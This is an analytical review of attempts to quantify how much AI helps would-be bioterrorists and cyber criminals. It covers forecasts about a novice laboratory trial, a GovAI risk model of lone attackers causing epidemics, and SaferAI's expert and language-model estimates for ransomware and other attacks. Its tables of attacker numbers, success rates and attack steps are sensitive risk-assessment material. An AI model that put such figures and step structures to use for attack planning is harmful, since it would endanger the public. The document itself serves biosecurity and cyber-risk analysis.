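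The virologists were less wrong about what AI would add. Their medians imply that it would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The post-hoc estimate for the core tasks is also about 1.3, but it is very uncertain, and ratios of group medians are only a rough guide. The superforecasters clearly predicted the success rates better, but it is harder to say whether they predicted the uplift better.

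The institute checked whether the order of the groups could be due to chance in who took part. It repeatedly drew new panels at random from the actual answers. In more than 75% of these resamples, the superforecasters gave the lowest predictions, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists gave the highest. However, none of the differences was statistically significant in conventional tests. The virologists' higher prediction for the AI group came closest, with a p-value of 0.065, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise about 6.5% of the time if the groups did not really differ. These tests compare averages, while the table shows medians.

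The institute also scored each respondent on twelve questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists among the 77 respondents made the top 15, though about three would be expected to if profession made no difference.

This is some evidence that a forecasting record matters more than knowledge of the field, at least when predicting an experiment. But all twelve questions concerned one trial in which novices did badly, so anyone inclined to give low numbers would have scored well on most of them. If the novices had done well, the virologists might have come first. Hong and colleagues also note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. Superforecasters may have learned to expect less from any intervention, a useful habit that does not require insight into biology.

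Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI, so it isn't always right to expect less of it. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to match the virologists on the written test. A similar mix of people then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

### From 0.3% to 0.2%

Before the respondents knew the result, the institute asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

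Three months later, 65 of them learned the result and answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, although the institute wrote in its summary that most had lowered them slightly. Among the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial's result, the figure fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The experts had expected 27% success and saw 5%, but they cut their risk estimate by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. A cut that small can make sense because much of the 0.3% has nothing to do with novices and chatbots. The question also covers laboratory accidents, states, and skilled people who don't need AI. Suppose a forecaster attributes 0.2 percentage points to these and 0.1 to novices with AI. Even if the trial convinced her that AI gives novices no help, she should go no lower than 0.2%. The trial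 could not justify that much confidence, since it had so few successes and tested models from 2025, while the question was about 2028. Even the cut to 0.2% would therefore be too large for her. A forecaster who attributed most of the risk to novices with AI would have reason to cut further.

The respondents also said how the results of a 2026 repeat of the trial, with newer models, would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. The median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. So they thought the trial was relevant, but they expected a fivefold rise in laboratory success to raise the outbreak risk only a little more than twofold.

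These answers allow a rough check on the original 0.3% estimate. Suppose a forecaster expects a trial to find either large or little uplift, and would put the risk at 0.7% if it were large and 0.2% if it were little. Her estimate before the trial should be 0.3% only if she gives large uplift a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%. If she gave it a 60% chance, her estimate should have been 0.5%.

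The median respondent had expected AI to more than double the success rate, which seems closer to the second case. This check is rough, because the 0.7% is for a later trial with a wider gap between the groups. Still, many respondents probably did not base their risk estimates on what novices can do in a laboratory, which would help explain why the estimates changed so little after the trial. The respondents who predicted the trial best also gave estimates of the outbreak risk similar to everyone else's, so the large disagreement about that risk must be mostly about something else, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

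The second round of answers varied much less than the first. The institute takes this as a sign of growing consensus. But the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

### The same 0.3% after the condition had been met

The experts in the 2025 survey had also put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and had said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it did in April 2025. The institute questioned the new panel later that year, before the trial's result. If the new panel had shared the first panel's reasoning, its median should have been close to 1.5%, but it was again 0.3%.

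The two surveys are not directly comparable. They had different participants, and the new 0.3% comes from experts and superforecasters together, while the old figure came from experts alone. The new definition also counts an outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths, which if anything makes the event more likely and so widens the gap between the two panels' estimates.

Perhaps the second panel thought the written test less important once a model had passed it, or the first panel had imagined a more capable model. People may also overstate how much a future event would change their minds. Only surveying the first panel again could separate these explanations from a difference between the two groups. Until then, the second panel's answers are a reason to doubt that passing the test made experts in general think the risk five times higher.

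### Large uplift on a computer

In the same month as Active Site's result, another study of novices found a large benefit from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with a technical background and some programming experience, were each assigned to one of these conditions and did longer tasks, mostly one each.

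AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers was about 3.4 times as high with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

AI made no significant difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the group without AI didn't have to search for it. On most sets the best model alone did better than novices using AI, and the novices may have held the models back by doubting good answers. The study is limited because only ten people did the written tasks and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

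The two results are compatible. The task in the computer study was to produce an answer, which a model can supply directly, while participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and then act correctly on the answer.

The laboratory trial also required success at every core task. If a project needs three right answers in a row, and people get each one right 5% of the time without AI and 17% of the time with it, AI raises the chance of getting all three about fortyfold, from 0.0125% to 0.5%. But even with AI only one person in 200 would finish, so a trial with 77 people in each group would probably record no successes in either. When success rates are this low, a large uplift on each question may not change the number of finished projects. If models improve until people get each answer right 80% of the time, about half would get all three.

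*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, diagnose problems, carry out the physical work and recover from failures. The Active Site trial and the computer study together suggest that AI in 2025 helped a good deal with finding information and much less with the physical work.

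### Waiting for a second trial

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to running more. Reflection, the developer that published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Its completed trial compared only the written plans that novices made with two different models.

In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, argues that such trials should take place about every six months. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so under this proposal they would still use benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check what the benchmark scores mean. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million,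 but Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run one, since this trial occupied a team of four for more than a year.

His proposal accepts some risk between trials. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

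More trials with novices would also leave out trained biologists, who may be closest to succeeding. They can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills that the participants lacked, so AI might help them in ways that these trials would not show. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

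The Forecasting Research Institute has already collected predictions for a repeat of the trial. After learning the first result, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is narrow, given that the same people's predictions had been far off a few months earlier and that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, developers have since fixed many of the models' mistakes.

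## A calculation from a test result to the yearly risk of bioterrorism

If a later trial finds that AI does help novices make a virus, a model could be used to turn that result into a yearly risk of an epidemic. Righetti built the model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It multiplies six factors, from how many people could afford an attempt to how many would die.

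The model covers only lone attackers, meaning one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so the total risk from AI in biology should be higher than the model's results.

### From graduates to deaths

Righetti divides the world's potential attackers by education, because skill varies so much between the groups. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

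| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Expert judgement |
| Share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan | 65% | 26% | 26% | Reference classes |
| People who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Historical cases and reference classes |
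| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Expert judgement |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Historical epidemics |

A reference class is a set of better-documented events that seem similar enough to suggest how often a rare one happens.

The number of people is the best-supported factor. Righetti started from American degree statistics, removed people without enough savings to equip a laboratory, and scaled the result up to the world.

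Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with laboratory work outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. His estimates draw heavily on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters, so the two sets of results are not independent.

Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from terrorist plots and the survey that each time the time spent doubles, about half of those still trying give up. He checked this against how quickly people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. Of those who keep trying for a month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year.

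The rest of the plan includes getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts (21%) by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded. Two of 32 plots against American presidents injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Righetti sets his figures higher than he would expect for the average novice, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable. He labels this factor in his summary tables as the share who would be caught or stopped, but uses it in the calculation as the share who succeed.

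The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from multiplying three estimates. Righetti gives a 40% chance that known viruses include a suitable one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and the product is 16%. He relied mainly on private conversations with experts, and he published few details to avoid helping attackers.

He based his estimate of deaths on studies of natural epidemics. Most of these studies imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

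### What the AI scenario changes

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. AI also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The Active Site trial found no such gain with models from 2025.

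The 10-point gain explains only part of the increase. Multiplying the rounded inputs, and changing them one after another, gives the following:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| STEM graduates become twice as likely to try | 0.81% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.93% |
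| Others' laboratory success rises to 1%, and they become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The total is slightly above Righetti's 1.05% because he draws each factor from a range of values in a simulation. The trial result alone triples the risk. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions that AI this capable would also help other people and tempt more of them to try. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial with STEM graduates could not confirm them.

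Righetti adds nothing to the total for help with planning. Righetti assumes that a fall in average ability offsets this help, since people who needed AI to get through the laboratory work would be less capable than those who managed without it.

Even the tripling may be an overestimate. Participants in a trial are paid to stay for three months, but by Righetti's own estimate only about a third of attackers would last that long. If a 10-point gain in the trial meant a gain of only 3 points among attackers, the trial result would raise the risk to about 0.25% instead of 0.47%.

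### Why expected deaths may be higher than 12,000

Dividing the headline figure of 12,000 extra deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points of probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but the model's assumed figure is 2.5 million. With 2.5 million, the yearly deaths would be about 3,750 without AI and 26,000 with it.

The likely reason is that the headline figures are medians. Righetti ran the model 100,000 times with different values for each factor, and describes 2,000 deaths as the median result. His range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution has the skewed (lognormal) shape he uses for most factors, the median is about 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics raise the mean to about 2.5 million.

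Expected deaths are a mean, so a median understates them. If the final results are also lognormal, the published ranges imply means about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

Righetti also considers AI that helps discover new viruses. The probability rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because he assumes the epidemics would be deadlier.

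### Intent moves the answer most

Because the model multiplies its factors, doubling one for every group doubles the result. Some factors are more uncertain than others. In Righetti's 90% ranges, the highest value is 4 times the lowest for the number of STEM graduates and the chance of an epidemic, 40 times for graduates' laboratory success, and 100 times for intent and deaths per epidemic. Deaths per epidemic don't affect whether an epidemic happens, so intent contributes most to the uncertainty about that.

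Raising intent and skill together increases the estimated deaths by more than the sum of their separate effects. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% alone leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising the share who try to one per million alone leaves it below 33,000. With both changes, the median exceeds 100,000.

Righetti estimated intent in several ways:

| Source of the estimate | People who would try, per million per year |
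|---|---|
| Past cases of people who might have wanted an epidemic weapon | 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate American presidents | 0.1 |
| Extremist beliefs, and how often people act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters, for STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100 |
| Figure used in the model for STEM graduates | 0.03 |

The figure for assassination plots appears to be a mistake. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year), while an appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix must be right, because about 175 million American adults over nearly eighty years make almost 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that many person-years is roughly one per 400 million. The rate is therefore about 0.0025 per million person-years, forty times lower than the table's figure and well below the 0.03 in the model.

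The appendix also estimates much lower intent overall, with one person in a billion seriously trying in a given year, while the model uses one in 33 million for STEM graduates. If the appendix's figure applied to everyone without a biology PhD, and AI still doubled it, the scenario would raise the yearly probability from 0.12% to 0.28%, rather than to 1%. Biology PhDs would then account for most of the increase.

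Another check is to compare the estimate with the historical record. If 0.03 per million a year applies to all 20 million STEM graduates, about 18 of them would have spent at least a month on an epidemic weapon over thirty years. Righetti counts about two comparable cases, but he points out that abandoned and foiled plots often leave no public trace. For ricin, a poison, public records show about one American incident every three years, but some experts told him that the real number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year. If work on epidemic weapons is under-recorded to the same degree, that would more than explain the gap between two cases and 18, though nobody outside the security services can check whether it is.

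Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's draft, including his numbers, before answering, so their estimates are weaker support for the model than independent ones would be. Some of their ranges did not overlap. The online summary of Righetti's report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, with about 10,000 deaths a year, so readers may see either set of figures.

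### Few attackers would want such a weapon

Many biosecurity practitioners think intent is very low and will stay low. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports interviews she conducted for the Golden Gate Institute for AI with people who have decades of laboratory experience. They said biological weapons are rare partly because an attacker can't control when a virus spreads, and a programme to vaccinate the attacker's own side would be hard to hide. Like the sceptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament, they also said that nobody can aim a virus and that simpler weapons, such as bombs and cyber attacks, suit almost any purpose better.

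AI makes those other attacks easier too, so Olvera argues that it has not yet changed the choice much. This challenges Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of people willing to try. But without that doubling, his other inputs still give a yearly probability of about 0.7%, because AI helps those who would have tried anyway succeed more often. To lower this estimate much further, the practitioners would also have to show that very few people want such a weapon today.

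Some evidence suggests that they are right. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and COVID-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biology. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count that Righetti cites.

The argument is weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. A conventional bomb could not kill hundreds of thousands of people, so it is no substitute for a pathogen. Lone attackers may also have fewer people they want to protect than an organisation does. Righetti cites online communities that discuss releasing a pathogen and accept that it would kill indiscriminately. Such people are very rare, but the model's estimate requires only a few among more than 200 million people.

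Intent can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and a widely reported biological attack might inspire imitators. Olvera warns that economic upheaval could give more people a grievance, and that attackers would find a biological weapon more attractive if they could aim it at a particular group.

### Intent and skill seldom meet

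Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do usually lack the skill to make a virus. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point about trained biologists, who rarely turn their skills to weapons.

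Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that skill and malice are seldom found in the same person but thinks that AI could change this. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he worries that a powerful model would give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. If he is right, the number of trained biologists who have turned to terrorism is a poor guide to the future risk, because the new attackers would not be trained biologists.

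Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the probability of an epidemic in Righetti's figures, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one. In the AI scenario, STEM graduates account for about 60%. Most of the risk would then come from people who could almost never have succeeded before, so past attacks could not show how dangerous these people would be with AI.

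The record of attacks is still useful evidence of how many people want to try. It is much weaker evidence of how many would succeed if the work became easier, or of how many never tried because it was too hard.

### How many people could do it today

The practitioners also object that the work is too difficult, and the trial with novices partly supports them. Experts who stress tacit knowledge told Righetti that new students need months to carry out such procedures, even under supervision. Others replied that many well-known examples of tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that kits and simpler methods have since made the work easier. Olvera expects that robots and automated laboratories could further reduce the skill required.

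Getting materials is an obstacle too, though the experts Righetti interviewed mostly thought it a smaller one than the laboratory work. Many companies screen orders for dangerous DNA, but most equipment is not tightly controlled. Officials found an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a breach of building rules, without knowing what kind of laboratory it was.

Planning may deserve more attention than it gets. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill hundreds of people in 1995, but its crude method of release limited the deaths to 14. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the planning of an attack less well than the laboratory work. If AI helped with planning more than Righetti assumes, his estimate would be too low.

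Even the sceptical practitioners disagree about how many people could succeed today. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skill and facilities to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students. He removed those who lacked the right techniques or equipment, or who could not work out the method from published papers. That left 6,000 to 10,000 people, and he thought the private sector might raise the total by half or even triple it.

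Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and industry scientists. He assumed that one in ten knows how to complete a crucial late step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could use it unsupervised for long enough. Multiplying these shares leaves 40 to 70 people.

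Righetti's estimate for biology PhDs works out at roughly 6,000 Americans, if the United States has the share of the world's total he assumes. That is close to Sharkey's figure and about a hundred times Montague's. If Montague is right and the same holds in other countries, the estimated risk without AI would fall by about three quarters, even with every other input unchanged. However, Righetti assumes that attackers could equip their own laboratory, so Montague's limit on unsupervised access may not apply to them.

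The two experts disagreed mainly about how hard the late step is and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night.

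## A panel of cyber security specialists and nine models of attack

Researchers have much more data on cyber attacks than the few cases Righetti had to work from, but they still have to ask experts what AI will add. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, asked specialists what a model's score on a hacking test implies for a criminal's chance of success. It published a small pilot in March 2025 and a study of nine kinds of attack in December.

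### Two groups that read the same test differently

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which concerned criminals who send targeted emails to staff at a large American company, install malicious software (malware) on its systems and steal from it. The experts judged only one step of this attack, whether the criminals create and install working malware. They started from a 25% chance of success without an LLM, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

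The test was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. The pilot used five exercises, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed with help from an LLM that could solve that exercise but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss and two and a half minutes to revise.

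The specialists estimated that the best models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated that a model that could solve even the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Nine experts took part, but two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others for misreading the question. The numbers from the harder exercises therefore come from only five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other.

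The two groups disagreed sharply. The final estimates in Group A were 55%, 60% and 60% for an exercise that had taken the fastest team about four hours, while both people in Group B said 33%. The average of all five, 48%, is not close to any individual estimate.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that a competition exercise is a single, self-contained problem, while real malware has to handle many connected ones. It added that few criminals know how to get good results from an LLM.

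Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages for the four-hour exercise from 18 to 25 percentage points. If SaferAI had run only one group, the agreement within it would have made its answer look reliable.

The question also did not specify how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, or whether the LLM could solve the exercise every time or only once, so the experts had to make their own assumptions. Some experts said that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

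Both groups accepted what the model could do but disagreed about what that meant for a real attack, so more hacking exercises would not settle the argument. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials.

### From nine scenarios to a sum of money

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the approach from one step of an attack to nine complete attacks. To choose them, SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were rare, unrealistic or nearly the same as another, and those in which it expected AI to make little difference.

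The nine models range from an amateur who tricks a firm into paying a false invoice to a leading state's hacking unit that steals weapon designs. The models in between cover criminals who steal data, sell stolen passwords, knock websites offline or hold files to ransom, and state hackers who cut off electricity. The ransom and electricity scenarios each have two versions, one with a smaller target and one with a larger one.

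For each scenario, SaferAI estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. It used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, to divide each attack into steps, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed.

The best-documented example is ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs of about ten people rent the ransomware from a larger criminal organisation and use it against firms with 75 to 250 employees. They also threaten to publish stolen data.

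SaferAI first estimated the harm these gangs do without AI. It assumed that about 700 gangs and individuals rent ransomware in this way and that 200 of them are ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40% of the ten-person gangs pursue firms of this size, that 40% of those both lock files and steal data, and that 29% of those break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40.

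The estimate of 200 attempts a year per gang is a compromise between three calculations: 150 based on the hours a gang can work, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang together.

The estimate of 350 attempts a year may be much too high. Most of the records behind it show roughly three to six successes a year per "affiliate", a word the study elsewhere uses for a whole gang. The calculation treats these as successes per person and multiplies by ten. If they are per gang, the estimate falls to about 35 attempts a year, although two of the records concern individual criminals.

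The attack has nine steps that can fail, and SaferAI put the chance of success at each between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, they give 6.4%. About 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000, so the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Recovery costs the victim another $650,000. The expected harm is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

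SaferAI compared this with known ransom payments. It estimates that about 3,000 people work in the trade. If all of them earned as much as the members of these ten gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a recorded $813 million in 2024. The two totals are close enough to offer some reassurance that errors in the separate factors have not combined to produce an absurd result. But the comparison tests only the ransoms, and recovery costs make up four fifths of the damage in the model.

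### Matching test scores to steps in an attack

SaferAI then needed a measure of AI ability that experts could connect to each factor. It examined about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another LLM to grade the answers. It kept Cybench and added BountyBench, which tests whether an AI model can find, exploit or repair real software flaws. The flaws come from schemes in which companies pay people to report them.

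Some of the matches are weak. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive or bargain with people, which matters for fraud and ransom negotiations. SaferAI linked negotiation to Cybench because some of the benchmark's exercises involve cryptography, and a victim whose files are well encrypted may be more willing to pay. It acknowledges that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

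### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Under the IDEA protocol, each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, with ranges and reasons. They then had to repeat the estimates after a discussion led by superforecasters.

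The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder.

Part of the reason is that a step which already succeeds 70% of the time can become at most 1.4 times as likely to succeed, while the number of gangs could double or grow tenfold. Experts who agree that AI will make every step nearly certain to succeed can therefore give very different estimates of the total harm.

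The experts also disagreed about how criminals work. Some thought AI could bring in few new gangs because the main obstacle is being accepted by the organisations that rent out ransomware, rather than technical skill. One of these organisations asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using older ransomware that is freely available. The experts also differed on whether gangs would attempt more attacks. Some stressed how much work AI could automate, while others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention from the police.

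Probability estimates for ransom negotiation were among the most varied. The experts disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at persuading victims to pay, and several thought the benchmark offered little guidance.

A few answers suggest tiredness or confusion. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has a reason to give a wider range, but some did this consistently and others hardly at all.

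SaferAI cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for this kind of work. Lorenz and Fritz describe a landmark American assessment, NUREG-1150, in which several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for five nuclear plants. Murray and colleagues note in their paper on method that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

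The precedent shows that regulators can use expert estimates when they have no better evidence, but it does not show that nine people can produce usable estimates for AI. Criminals are also harder to model than reactors because they change their behaviour when defences improve.

### One language model with five job descriptions

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could ask of its panel. It had human estimates of what AI adds for only one scenario. For the other eight, it told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

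SaferAI also had the language model make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the panel's. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%.

Those differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If one estimator puts each of three quantities 70% lower than another does, the product is 97% lower. For total risk, the human experts' estimated increase was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

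The five simulated specialists' estimates were also closer to one another than the human experts' were. All five specialists were the same model with different instructions, so this agreement is not a sign of accuracy. They sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had specified that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

The table shows what the language model's most likely values imply for the ransomware scenario. The chance of success and the totals come from multiplying those values.

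| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected harm per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The best AI of October 2025 raises the chance of success at each step of the attack by at most 12 percentage points, and the other factors by only 8% to 20%. Together, these increases make the total two and a half times as high. Assessors who examined one capability at a time could judge each increase too small to matter.

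This multiplication is only an illustration, because it uses only the most likely values and leaves out how uncertain each one is. SaferAI instead ran a simulation that picked one estimator at random, drew a value for every factor from that estimator's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process 100,000 times. Drawing all the values from the same estimator matters because someone who expects AI to help criminals a lot with one factor will probably expect the same for the others.

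The simulation's most likely total with the best AI of October 2025 is $103 million, which is not comparable to the $102 million total without AI. The $102 million comes from simple multiplication, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, with 90% of the results between $9 million and $1.7 billion.

### Seven of the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the simulated expected harm was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The increase was largest for the amateur with false invoices, because the language model rated AI as already helpful for researching victims and writing convincing emails. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

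*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. It presents them as a starting point for criticism, and as more useful for comparing risks than for measuring them.

SaferAI had already removed the scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the count of seven does not mean that AI helps with seven ninths of all cyber attacks. The count also comes mostly from a language model's assessment of what language models can do for criminals.

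The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, where the estimated harm fell. In the language model's explanation, the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but a state's hackers could stop using a tool that made their work worse.

Part of the fall comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, divided by six. If the range without AI is 1 to 40 attackers and 10 is the most likely number, the average is 13.5. If the language model then keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The estimated harm falls by about a quarter, although nobody has suggested that there will be fewer attackers.

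The same fault appeared in some of the other scenarios. Increases elsewhere outweighed it, but the uplift estimates for those scenarios may still be too low. Other simplifications make the estimates too high. SaferAI assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, as if no safeguard worked, and that defenders do not respond with better AI of their own. It made the second assumption because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

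### Predicting a test score and predicting harm

Lorenz and Fritz tested more directly whether language models can replace an expert panel. Fritz also worked on the nine-scenario study. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each simulate panels of five experts. They then gave the panels the scores of various AI systems on a cyber security benchmark and asked them to predict one score that had been left out.

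Across three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 would mean the predictions rose exactly in line with the results. The predictions improved when the panels had more information. On Cybench, the correlation was close to zero or negative when the panels could not see the names of the AI systems or the benchmark, and above 0.85 when they could see both.

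These are good results for the task, but the panels were predicting what an AI system can do on a test, which is the starting point of SaferAI's method. Judging what the test score means for criminals is harder, and the two groups in the pilot disagreed widely about it even though they had the same information about the model's ability.

The task was also easier than estimating the damage an AI system might cause. The panels could see how similar systems had scored on the same benchmark, but nobody has a comparable list of the damage that earlier systems caused. On BountyBench, the scores alone, without any names, were enough for a correlation of about 0.82.

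Estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still be far too low or too high. If the true values are 10, 20 and 40 and the estimates are 1, 2 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is a tenth of the true value. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also measured the average error on the benchmarks, but this error can't be measured for harm that nobody can observe.

Lorenz and Fritz accept that such tests cannot validate the final estimates. They treat the tests as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, so failure would rule out a language model.

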